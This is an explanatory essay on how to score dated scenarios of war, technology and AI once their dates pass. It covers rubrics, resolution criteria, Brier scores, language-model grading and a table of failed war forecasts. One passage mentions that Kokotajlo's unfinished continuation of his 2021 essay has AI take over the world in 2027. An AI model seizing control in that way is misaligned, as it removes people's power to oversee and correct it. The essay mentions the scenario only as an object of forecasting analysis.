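# Scoring dated scenarios of war, technology and AI after their dates have passed

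## What is a dated scenario, and what can a score tell us about it?

A dated scenario is a published narrative of future events that gives a year, month or day for at least some of them. People have written dated scenarios about war, technology and, in recent years, artificial intelligence (AI). Once the dates have passed, anyone can compare the scenario with what happened and score it.

One example is *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), which described the development of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. It was published in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Under 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that the shortage of computer chips was finally easing because the industry had built many new factories, and that China and the United States were in a "full-on chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. The United States did restrict chip exports to China in late 2022,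 as Scott Alexander noted in *Introducing AI 2027*. But the chip shortage grew worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, and nearly all the new factories ran late, as Collier (2026) pointed out in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast the factories would be built.

A claim is one statement from a scenario that a reader can mark right, partly right or wrong, and this passage contains several. The claim about factories is a capability claim, about what a technology, army or organisation will be able to do, and it failed. The claim about export controls is an intent claim, about what a government, company or group will want and choose to do. It came true, though how well depends on the reading. Collier took 2024 as the year the chip battle was supposed to begin, which makes Kokotajlo's date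 two years late. Kokotajlo's words, taken literally, only describe how things would stand in 2024, and the controls were in force by then. The lead time, meaning the time between a scenario's publication and the date it gives for an event, was about two and a half years, but the controls came little more than a year after publication.

### Forecasts, wargames, warnings and sets of futures

A probability forecast consists of an event, a deadline and a probability, such as a 70% chance by the end of the year. With enough forecasts, a scorer can check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Most sentences in a story have no probability attached, so the scorer cannot tell which ones the author would have bet on. Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is far less likely to come true than a few targeted claims, and that he sees the two methods as complementary. *A Better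 Crystal Ball* (Scoblic 2020) likewise urged national-security planners to reconcile scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting.

Wargames are easy to mistake for predictions because they often have dates too. In *The First Battle of the Next War*, Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023) ran 24 iterations of a game in which China launches an amphibious invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They based the rules on weapons data and past operations such as the Normandy landings, ran a base case with the most likely assumptions, and then varied those assumptions. In most runs the invasion failed, with heavy losses on all sides. The researchers assumed the invasion would happen, but wrote that modelling it "does not imply that it is inevitable or even probable", and that Beijing might choose diplomatic isolation, economic coercion or a blockade instead. The game therefore tested whether China had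 the capability to invade successfully and did not address whether it intended to invade.

Some authors describe a bad future in the hope that readers will prevent it. The nuclear strategist and futurist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener expressed this hope in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes them on the subject. Ideally, they wrote, one would predict conditions, see how outcomes depend on policy and then change the policy, but they found this chain "very tenuous" beyond five or ten years. A warning that works makes its own prediction false, so authors can excuse a failed prediction by saying that people heeded the warning. Because predicted disasters also fail to arrive for unrelated reasons, a scorer should accept that excuse only with evidence that somebody acted on the text.

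Scenarios written as recommendations raise a similar problem. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, calls its latest scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, introduced in *AI 2040* (2026), the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A low score might mean only that governments ignored the advice.

Professional planners use the word "scenario" in yet another sense. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, compared more than 400 full and partial definitions from the planning literature. They found broad agreement that a scenario is a plausible narrative, set in the future, about forces outside the planner's control, and that it belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. A dated scenario like Kokotajlo's fits this description except that it is not one of a set. The Centre for Future Generations did write a set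 in *Advanced AI possible futures*, which has five core scenarios with two paths each, for ten endings in all. If one of the ten comes close to events, the Centre will have shown that it covered the range of outcomes, but not that it could pick the right one. Kahn said his own approach was like describing the important horses in a race without trying to name the winner.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) falls in between. It follows one storyline to the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027, then splits into two endings at a decision about whether to slow down. A scorer can treat everything before the split as a single dated story. Kokotajlo and colleagues invite this by writing that their goal was "predictive accuracy" and that they were not recommending anything.

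### Why authors write stories at all

Kokotajlo's reason for writing a story rather than a list of forecasts, even though the story is bound to be wrong in many places, is that writing it teaches the writer something. In 2021 he wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. He observed that most fiction works backwards from an ending the author has already chosen. Working forwards forces the writer to ask at each step what would happen next, and sometimes there is no good answer. This can expose plot holes in a future that sounded reasonable in outline, or show that ordinary steps could lead to one that sounded absurd.

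Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, gave an example in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026). The team tried for some time to write a good ending in which humanity did not depend on solving its technical problems within two or three months, but they could not find one whose international politics seemed realistic to them. Kokotajlo had a similar experience with his earlier essay. He thought to ask how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings and desires only because he had reached the point in the story where people would be asking them about these.

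His other main reason is that scenarios can clarify disagreements. He told Collier that people who discuss AI in terms such as "fast takeoff" or "multipolar world" often talk past each other, and that laying two concrete stories side by side would show where they differ. Dates help show these differences. Kokotajlo admired some earlier AI stories by the researcher Paul Christiano but regretted that they had no dates, durations or numbers.

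Lifland named another purpose for writing a story, which is to reach a wide audience and make the subject feel more pressing than an abstract argument would. This purpose conflicts with accuracy, or at least does nothing to ensure it, and it remains relevant even where the authors say they aimed at prediction.

None of these purposes requires the story to be probable. Kahn and Wiener built "surprise-free" projections, which carry current trends forward as sensibly as current knowledge allows. They wrote that such a projection could be "'most probable' and still be quite improbable", since it might have a probability well under one in a hundred and still be more likely than each of 999 alternatives. They added that it would be most surprising if several decades passed without surprises.

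Lifland illustrated the same difficulty with numbers. Suppose there is a 3% chance of some extraordinary event each month. An author who writes down the most likely development for every month will always leave the event out. Yet the chance of no such event in 24 months is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so at least one is slightly more likely than not. The author can leave surprises out and make the scenario too calm, or include some and almost certainly pick the wrong ones. Lifland thought *AI 2027* was probably too calm.

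### The likeliest date and the middle date

A scenario has to put its central event in some year, and there are two common ways to choose. The modal forecast is the single most likely date. The median forecast is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Take an invented forecaster with these beliefs about some new technology:

| Year | Chance that it arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
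|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 82% |
| Later or never | 18% | – |

The mode is 2027, since no other year has as much as 20%. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. The median is later because the technology could arrive much later than 2027 but only a little earlier. A story in which it arrives in 2027, the forecaster's modal year, therefore describes something the forecaster gives a 25% chance of happening by the end of that year.

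*AI 2027* is set in the year its authors considered most likely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match top human experts across mental work. They explained in a November 2025 note that their median forecasts at publication were somewhat later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the team began drafting in early 2024, but it had moved later by the time they published. Lifland told Filan that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a great deal of work. If 2027 ends without AGI, the story will have been wrong about its main event, even though both men considered that outcome more likely than not when they published it.

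Confusing the mode with the median also distorts reports of how forecasters change their minds. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had compared its old mode with newer medians. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030. Comparing that with the modal year of 2027 suggests that his forecast slipped by more than three years, but his median moved later by only about two and a half years.

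Kokotajlo also posted his 2021 essay as *What 2026 looks like (Daniel's median future)*. Only quantities that can be put in order, such as dates, have a median. A whole story does not, so "median future" can mean little more than "my best guess".

### When the assumed condition never occurs

A premise is a condition the scenario assumes, and the scenario's later claims are tested only if it holds. One premise of the Taiwan game is that China invades. Suppose an analyst gives an invasion a 30% chance of happening, and a 90% chance of failing if it does. The combined claim, that China invades and fails, then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.9, or 27%. If China does not invade, the combined claim is false, but the 90% estimate is as credible as it was before, so it would be a mistake to mark that estimate right or wrong.

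In *AI 2027*, the premises are themselves predictions. China decides to steal the leading American company's model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI system) in early 2027, because by then AI is close to automating all coding. If AI reaches that level later than predicted, the absence of a theft in 2027 is little evidence of what China would do once AI got there. The scenario predicted the timing, so the delay still counts against it, but it should count only once, not again for every later event that depended on it.

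After a forecast misses, its author can nearly always find some unmet premise to excuse it, so it is fair to accept only premises the author stated in advance. The AI Futures Project stated one in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), where its forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Stating this is honest, but the exemption is large. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, the forecasts no longer apply, so a reader who wants to know what will actually happen has to estimate separately how likely a slowdown is.

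### Accuracy, skill and belief

A score most directly measures a scenario's accuracy, because the scorer compares its claims with events and counts how many were right. The author's skill is harder to judge, because a correct claim may have been obvious when the author made it. Judging skill requires a baseline, meaning what a simple rule or other informed people would have predicted at the same time. Muehlhauser found no baseline for *The Year 2000* because nobody had polled experts in 1967 on the book's technology predictions, so he could not tell how surprising each one would have seemed. In 2021, Kokotajlo challenged any later critic to produce a more accurate trajectory that they had written that year in similar detail. Such a trajectory would be a fair baseline, but the challenge is too narrow, because a simple extrapolation of trends would also be one, even without a detailed story.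 Luck can also make a claim correct, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

Readers usually care most about whether a good record so far should make them believe the part of the story that has not happened yet. When Collier asked Kokotajlo this about *AI 2027*, he replied that the record should count for something, "not zero, but not infinite either". He said that *AI 2027* looks fewer years ahead than his 2021 essay did, which should make it easier to get right. But it covers more technological change. The essay went from programs that predict text to chatbots, then to systems that reason in writing before they answer, and then to agents that carry out tasks. *AI 2027* adds large organisations of AI agents, systems that keep learning while in use, entirely new designs and an explosive acceleration of AI research.

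Forecasting skill may also fail to carry over from one subject to another. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, Philip Tetlock and co-authors analysed judgments made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at shorter range. A good record of predicting what AI systems can do is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster can predict how governments will use them.

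Even within one subject, early successes support the later chapters only if people who doubted those chapters expected something different in the meantime. In a later comment on his 2021 essay, Kokotajlo wrote that many people who thought transformative AI was more than 20 years away had found his story up to 2026 about right. In his unfinished continuation, AI took over the world in 2027. He believed that these readers had missed where the story was heading, and that events like those he described for 2026 would be strong evidence of a takeover soon afterwards. But if the readers were consistent, the same events also fitted their slower view, so the essay's success up to 2026 cannot by itself show which view is right.

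## How is a story turned into claims that can be marked?

Turning a story into a score takes seven steps. The scorer chooses which scenarios to score, splits each text into claims, sets aside claims that were already true at publication, and writes down what would make each remaining claim true. The scorer then marks those claims, records how far off their dates were, and compares the result with a baseline. Two careful scorers can agree on everything that happened and still reach very different scores because they made different choices in these steps.

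An invented scenario will serve as an example. Suppose that in March 2021 someone published this about their city:

> Passengers already buy tickets on their phones. In 2024 most of the new buses the city buys are electric. That June a driverless bus starts carrying passengers on a public route, and within a month the drivers' union goes on strike over it.

### Choosing scenarios and splitting them into claims

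Scenarios often become famous because parts of them came true, so scorers who choose scenarios from memory will overestimate how accurate scenarios are. Scorers can avoid this by writing down a selection rule before checking any outcomes, then scoring every scenario that fits it, including forgotten ones. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that all of them had poor records. Luu then had to add people from memory to include some accurate predictors, and warned that this could bias the comparison.

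Another option is to choose people who are famous for something other than their predictions. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned the research consultancy Arb Research to score Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. All three were famous for their science fiction, and Arb took predictions only from their nonfiction.

How the scorer divides the text into claims can also change the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to mark 172 predictions about 2009 from a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the statement about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, but considered the success trivial. Kurzweil scores 50% on this passage if it is counted as two claims and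 0% if it is counted as one. Counting it as one seems better, since the remark about local roads does little more than clarify the one about intelligent roads.

Linked statements also need a rule. A reader of Armstrong's results imagined four statements, three of which require the first. If all four come true, the forecaster can count four successes, but if the first fails, the forecaster may count only one failure. To score them fairly, the block should count as one claim, whether it succeeds or fails, if the later statements follow almost automatically from the first. If they could still fail when the first is true, they are separate claims with the first as their premise. Armstrong and Sotala likewise separate conditional predictions from other statements about AI. One of their examples is that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. The simplest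 way to track such conditions is to give the premise its own column in the scoring sheet.

In the bus scenario, the prediction of a strike assumes the driverless bus. The scorer sets aside the statement about phone tickets because it describes 2021 and isn't a prediction. Such statements can be harder to spot in real scenarios. The day after Kokotajlo posted his 2021 essay, which describes chatbots becoming popular, he learned that China already had a chatbot market worth $420 million a year with 10 million users. A claim that people would use chatbots was therefore already true. He added a real prediction, that the world market would grow faster than the 30% a year in an existing projection. A claim that something will continue, such as a war or a shortage, is still a prediction, though often an easy one.

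### Writing down what would count as true

Before looking up the outcome, the scorer writes resolution criteria for each claim, stating which event or threshold would make it true, by when, and according to which source. For the electric buses, the criterion might be that more than half of the buses the city ordered in 2024 were battery-electric, according to its procurement records. "Buys" in the original sentence could mean orders or deliveries, and a scorer who chose between them after seeing both figures could decide the result.

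Even ordinary words can make a claim hard to mark. In 2025 users of Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit before July. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that the final ruling was no and that many traders were angry about it.

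Better wording would have helped in that case, but it does not prevent every dispute. Wen and colleagues gave language models the rules of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones and asked which would end in a dispute. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They concluded that most disputes came from conflicting reports and changing facts, not the wording. Criteria should therefore name a second source in case the first fails.

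Dates need the same care. The instructions for a later round of marking, in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, gave volunteers the example of a predicted pandemic. They were to mark the prediction false or weakly false if the text said "2018", but true or weakly true if it said "around 2018". This follows the forecaster's wording, but it also rewards forecasters for being less exact.

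*Tracking expert influential predictions about AI* argues that vagueness benefits forecasters by protecting them from being caught out, and proposes that somebody else make their claims precise. A generous reader may then interpret a claim to fit whatever happened. One remedy is to have two people write the criteria without knowing the outcome. Where they still differ, the scorer can report the total under both a strict and a generous reading. Some claims will still be too vague to score, as Luu found with most of the predictions of the futurists John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler. The scorer should count these separately and show that count next to the score.

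Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, measured how much interpretation each forecast needed to become measurable. A scorer can do the same for a scenario by noting which criteria came from the text and which the scorer had to add.

### Marking with Arb's rubric

Arb Research gave each claim two marks, one for correctness and one for difficulty:

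| Mark | Correctness | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unambiguously wrong | – |
| 1 | Ambiguous or near miss | Common knowledge at the time |
| 2 | Unambiguously right | What most experts expected |
| 3 | – | Uncertain, but in line with a trend |
| 4 | – | Ahead of the trend, or unusually specific |
| 5 | – | Far-sighted, since no trend pointed to it |

The scorer multiplies the two marks for each claim and averages the products over all claims. The result can be anywhere from 0 to 10. Suppose that 70% of the buses the invented city ordered in 2024 were electric, that the driverless bus started in February 2025, and that the drivers never went on strike. The marks might be:

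| Claim | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most new buses in 2024 are electric | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A driverless bus starts in June 2024 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| The drivers strike within a month of its start | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

The average of correctness times difficulty is 2.7. This is lower than the product of the two averages, 3.3, because the scenario's most correct claim was also its easiest.

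Easy claims can inflate a score. If the scorer had kept the statement about phone tickets, it would have earned 2 for correctness and 1 for difficulty, and average correctness would have risen from 1.0 to 1.25. The average product of correctness and difficulty would have fallen slightly, from 2.7 to 2.5. Multiplying by difficulty therefore offers some protection, but only when the average product is above 2. Reporting the share of correct claims separately at each level of difficulty prevents easy successes from hiding failures on hard claims.

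The rubric also doesn't penalize long shots, since a wrong claim earns 0 however unlikely it was. A claim of difficulty 5 with a one-in-four chance of coming true earns 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points for stating something everybody knows. It also gives a mark of 1 to both near misses and ambiguous claims, so an author who nearly got a precise claim right receives the same credit as one who wrote something too vague to judge. This is another reason to count unscorable claims separately.

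Difficulty is the more subjective of the two marks, because events look more predictable after they have happened. Ideally, the person marking it has not seen the outcomes and uses only material from before the publication date.

### Who does the marking

The score for Kurzweil's predictions depends heavily on who marks them. Kurzweil counted 127 out of 147 as correct, or 86%. Armstrong's nine volunteers worked from their own list of 172, and 42% of their assessments were true or weakly true. For a separate group of volunteers, the figure was only 30%. Luu checked the Wikipedia list behind a popular article that repeated the 86% figure and found 7% correct. The lists differ, so the percentages are not exactly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for the lists to be the main explanation.

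Outside markers also make mistakes. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that volunteers might not know how far the newest technology had spread, while Kurzweil might overestimate its spread. The remedy for self-grading is to use at least two outside markers who work separately, and to publish each mark with its reason and evidence so that the author can object.

Authors who grade themselves can still make their work easy to check. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and planned to review them every year for 32 years. In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard* (Brooks, 2019), he copied the original tables and added a column of updates, leaving the original post unchanged, including its typos.

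The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also keeps the old wording of its forecasts and publishes a justification for each verdict. It counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts, and advises readers to treat the partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". The advice is sound, because graders have the most room to be generous when they award a partial hit. The forecasts made in 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if each partial hit counts as half.

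### Late events and missing baselines

The driverless bus in the example got a 1 because it came eight months late. The mark alone doesn't show that the event otherwise happened as described, so a scorer should record separately whether the event happened and how many months early or late it was. The lead time was 39 months and the bus took 47, so the scorer can also express the delay as a pace multiplier of 39/47, or about 0.83. If an event has not happened by the day of scoring, the scorer can only record a minimum delay.

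This separation matters because many forecasts fail on timing. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. Its authors marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The miss should stand because the forecast had a one-year deadline, but an analyst judging whether the authors understood the conflict would also want to know that the event came later.

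Counting late events as plain successes is just as misleading. The 86% claimed for Kurzweil includes 12 predictions that were "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two. Without them his figure would be 78%. Some predictions can also be postponed indefinitely. Luu found that Kurzweil's date for unlimited life expectancy moved 18 years in 15 years, from 2011 in a 2001 essay to 2029 in a 2016 statement. A scorer should therefore always use the date in the original text.

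The last step is to compare the success rate with how well someone else would have done, which depends on the claims. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, generated 1,499 questions about events in late 2025, and only 29% had the answer yes. Answering no every time would have been right about 71% of the time. Luu gives the example of the economist Bryan Caplan, who was right 100% of the time, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's bad ones. A scenario author mostly predicts that things will happen, many of them unusual, so a success rate of 50% could be impressive.

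The best baseline comes from people who judged the same claims when they were published. One of Armstrong's readers remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A scorer could use such notes to work out how often an ordinary reader was right, though other readers pointed out that thinking of a prediction is harder than agreeing or disagreeing with it. If no one recorded such judgments, the scorer can extend the trends visible at publication, or assume that nothing changes, and mark the resulting predictions against the same criteria.

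### Why the Brier score does not work for stories

Forecasting researchers usually prefer the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened. As Labderia's *Predictions Ranking Methodology* gives it, the formula is:

BS = (1/N) × Σ (fₜ − oₜ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fₜ is the probability given to event t, and oₜ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event 80% gets (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* gives 0.32 for the same case because it uses an older version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2 and doubles every result.

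A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. A better baseline gives every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that occur. On the questions from Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster who gave every event a 29% chance would have scored about 0.21, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134.

A story usually gives no probability fₜ for its claims. If the scorer assumes that the author was 100% sure of every claim, each true claim scores 0 and each false one scores 1, so the Brier score is just the share of false claims. This also penalizes authors for certainty they never expressed. If the scorer guesses the probabilities instead, the score partly measures those guesses. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer therefore called the Brier score inappropriate for such predictions and used Arb's subjective marks. Researchers who study AI forecasting often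 leave stories out. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) covers only predictions that explicit scoring rules can check and excludes "non-scorable narrative commentary". Authors could solve the problem by attaching probabilities to a few central claims when they publish.

### Can language models do the marking?

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting texts. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (2025), Jonny Spicer of the forecasting organisation Sage announced that he wanted to automate most of the process so that he could score many more people. He first tested OpenAI's o1 model on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model extracted 15, which matched 10 of Arb's, and seven of those 10 received the same correctness mark. Two of the four missing predictions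 were about fertility, and the model may have left them out because its instructions asked only for technology. The other two were about space, and the model had probably merged them with similar claims.

He next gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, which was a harder test because its predictions are less explicit than Asimov's. The model extracted 29 predictions. He judged 23 of them valid, including two he had missed when making his own list of 33. The model also merged separate claims, invented dates and resolved a prediction for 2030, which had not yet arrived.

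For the essay's claims about 2022 and 2023, the model's correctness marks differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, which is a poor result. He marked 12 of those claims right, five ambiguous and two wrong, so giving every claim a 2 would have been off by only 0.47 on average. But the model had no web search, and his marks were not a firm standard, since he had spent about an hour on the essay and relied mostly on intuition.

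Later systems with web search do much better at deciding what happened. Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch had three agents based on Gemini 3 Pro resolve each of their 1,499 questions. When the three disagreed, a fourth agent based on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 broke the tie. An expert then checked 100 questions by hand, taking an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four errors, from which the researchers estimated an accuracy of about 95%. Two of the errors were questions that should have been annulled because nobody could properly resolve them, and the Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none of the 1,499. This bias against annulling is a serious problem for scoring stories, where "cannot be decided" is often the right answer.

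Accuracy also varies by subject. In a Chainlink Labs study described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), OpenAI's older GPT-4o model resolved 1,660 Polymarket questions with 89.3% accuracy overall and 99.7% on sports. Answers that people submitted to the system that settles Polymarket's questions were 98.2% accurate.

Adding more models helps only a little. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three inexpensive models resolve 1,189 questions. Their combined vote was right 83.4% of the time, only one percentage point better than the best single model, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76% because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that others gave confidently. But on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence,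 they were right 97.9% of the time. A scorer could accept those answers and have people resolve the rest.

Others have used models to find and grade predictions in ordinary talk, which is closer to a story. Schnurr (2025) built a system that extracts predictions from the *All-In* podcast and grades them using web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok-4.1 agreed on 89% of the right-or-wrong grades, but given Kota's finding about shared mistakes, their agreement does not show that 89% of the grades were correct. Karpathy (2025), in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, had GPT-5.1 grade the comments in 930 discussions for about $58, but did not compare the grades with human ones. Automated grading is now cheap, but these projects do not establish how accurate it is on loosely worded predictions.

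The questions in the tests by Kota and by Bosse and colleagues came with written resolution criteria, which stories lack. For now, it makes sense for people to split the story and write the criteria, for several agents to look up the outcomes, and for people to then check every disagreement and a random sample of the rest. Models may take over more of the early work too. The FutureSearch system starts with questions that are clear in general meaning but too imprecise to resolve, much like sentences in a scenario, and adds exact criteria. However, it keeps only about one in nine of the questions it writes, after removing duplicates and any that seem ambiguous, hard to resolve or uninteresting. A scorer who filtered a scenario this way would mark only its clearest sentences.

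## How did dated war scenarios turn out?

Generals, officials and analysts have published many stories about wars that begin on a given date. The table below lists eleven whose dates have passed. None of these wars began on the date in the story.

Five of the scenarios come from *The Next War* (Weinberger and Schweizer, 1996), which describes wars that the United States might have to fight over the next dozen years and gives each an opening date. Caspar Weinberger, who had been Ronald Reagan's secretary of defense for nearly seven years, wanted Congress to reverse the military cuts that followed the Cold War. In the book, North Korea invades South Korea in April 1998 with China's support. A year later Iran tries to seize the Persian Gulf's oil and strikes Italy with a nuclear weapon. In 2003 a radical government ruins Mexico's economy, large numbers of migrants cross the border and the United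 States invades. Russia conquers Western Europe in 2006. In 2007 Japan sabotages the New York Stock Exchange and sets out to retake its wartime empire in the Pacific. According to a 1997 review in Publishers Weekly, the United States never does better than a stalemate with heavy losses.

The most famous book on the list is *The Third World War, August 1985* (1978), in which the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies attack NATO. General Sir John Hackett, who had commanded NATO's Northern Army Group, wrote it with a team of former officers and other experts. In 1994 the Taiwanese writer Cheng Lang-ping published a bestseller about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 1995. Another retired British general, Richard Shirreff, described a Russian attack on the Baltic states in *2017: War with Russia* (2016). Jeffrey Lewis, an American expert on nuclear weapons, wrote his novel *The 2020 Commission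 Report* (2018) as an official inquiry into North Korean nuclear attacks in March 2020.

In early 2023, General Mike Minihan, head of the US Air Force's transport and refuelling command, told his officers in a memo that he had a gut feeling there would be war with China in 2025. The newest case is a wargame about a Russian move into Lithuania in October 2026, which the German newspaper Die Welt and the Helmut Schmidt University of the German armed forces ran in December 2025.

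| Author | Year | Scenario date | Attacker and target | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackett | 1978 | 4 August 1985 | Warsaw Pact against NATO | Persuade NATO countries to rearm | No war, but the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 |
| Cheng | 1994 | August 1995 | China against Taiwan | Remind Taiwan of the risk, as he later put it | No invasion, but missile tests from July 1995 |
| Weinberger and Schweizer | 1996 | 6 April 1998 | North Korea and China against South Korea | Reverse US defence cuts | No war |
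| Weinberger and Schweizer | 1996 | 4 April 1999 | Iran against its Gulf neighbours | Same | No war |
| Weinberger and Schweizer | 1996 | 7 March 2003 | United States against Mexico | Same | No war |
| Weinberger and Schweizer | 1996 | 7 February 2006 | Russia against Western Europe | Same | No war |
| Weinberger and Schweizer | 1996 | 19 August 2007 | Japan against the US and Pacific neighbours | Same | No war |
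| Shirreff | 2016 | 2017 | Russia against the Baltic states | Urge NATO to defend its eastern members better | No attack |
| Lewis | 2018 | March 2020 | North Korea against South Korea, Japan and the US | Show how miscalculation could start a nuclear war | No attack |
| Minihan | 2023 | 2025 | China against the US, over Taiwan | Make his command prepare | No war |
| Die Welt wargame | 2025 | October 2026 | Russia against Lithuania | Examine how Germany would decide | No attack |

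Some of these countries later went to war, but not as the scenarios described. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but Ukraine is not in NATO. The Iran war of 2026 came 27 years after the date Weinberger and Schweizer gave.

Pipes and Clawson (1999) interviewed Weinberger for the *Middle East Quarterly* on 6 May 1999, the day on which Iran sets off a nuclear device in the book, and asked whether he was expecting news from Tehran. He said he felt "guarded optimism" about Iran, though he thought it would probably get a bomb eventually. He was worried that day about the war in Kosovo, where NATO was bombing Yugoslavia, which is not one of the book's five enemies.

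### Hackett and the strains inside the Soviet Union

Hackett's war lasts from 4 to 22 August 1985. The Warsaw Pact invades West Germany, and NATO barely stops it. The Soviet leaders then destroy Birmingham with a single nuclear missile, Britain and America destroy Minsk in return, and a coup in Moscow ends both the war and the Soviet Union.

The military outcome is a poor guide to what Hackett expected. Michaels (2016), in *General Sir John Hackett's The Third World War*, found that an earlier draft was much worse for NATO. In that draft, the Warsaw Pact reached the French border in as little as four days and occupied West Germany, and NATO needed two years to mount a counter-invasion. Several retired American and West German generals told Hackett that publishing this would undermine public confidence in the alliance, so he rewrote it. The historian Adam Seipp, writing in War Room, the online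 journal of the US Army War College, quotes a letter in which Hackett explained that "the object of a cautionary tale is to make children behave better". Hackett thought that scaring them too badly would defeat the purpose. In a later podcast, *Past Visions of Future Wars* (Seipp, Bruscino and Granieri, 2020), Seipp added that Hackett privately considered even the published book far too optimistic.

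The Soviet Union collapsed in every draft, including those without nuclear weapons. In the story, the Kremlin attacks because its leaders fear that the balance of power is turning against them and that weakness at home will eventually bring down the state. Some experts found the collapse absurd. In *The Empire Disintegrates*, a review of the 1982 sequel for Reason, the military historian Jeffrey Record granted that the Soviet Union had serious internal problems, but called it "self-delusion" to think that these would doom it in wartime. He suggested that Hackett should have put "wishful musings" in the title.

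The Soviet Union had broken up by the end of 1991, nine years after that review. Its last leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had been negotiating a treaty that would give its republics more autonomy. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, shortly before the planned signing. According to the National Security Archive (2016), the failed coup humiliated Gorbachev, made a hero of the Russian president Boris Yeltsin and led to the country's breakup.

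Under Arb's rubric of correctness times difficulty, six of Hackett's claims might be marked like this:

| Claim | Correctness | Difficulty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO strengthens its conventional forces before 1985 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Poland sees serious unrest | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Yugoslavia falls into crisis after the death of its leader, Tito | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Iran remains an important Western ally | 0 | 2 | 0 |
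| The Warsaw Pact attacks NATO in August 1985 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| The Soviet Union breaks up the same month | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

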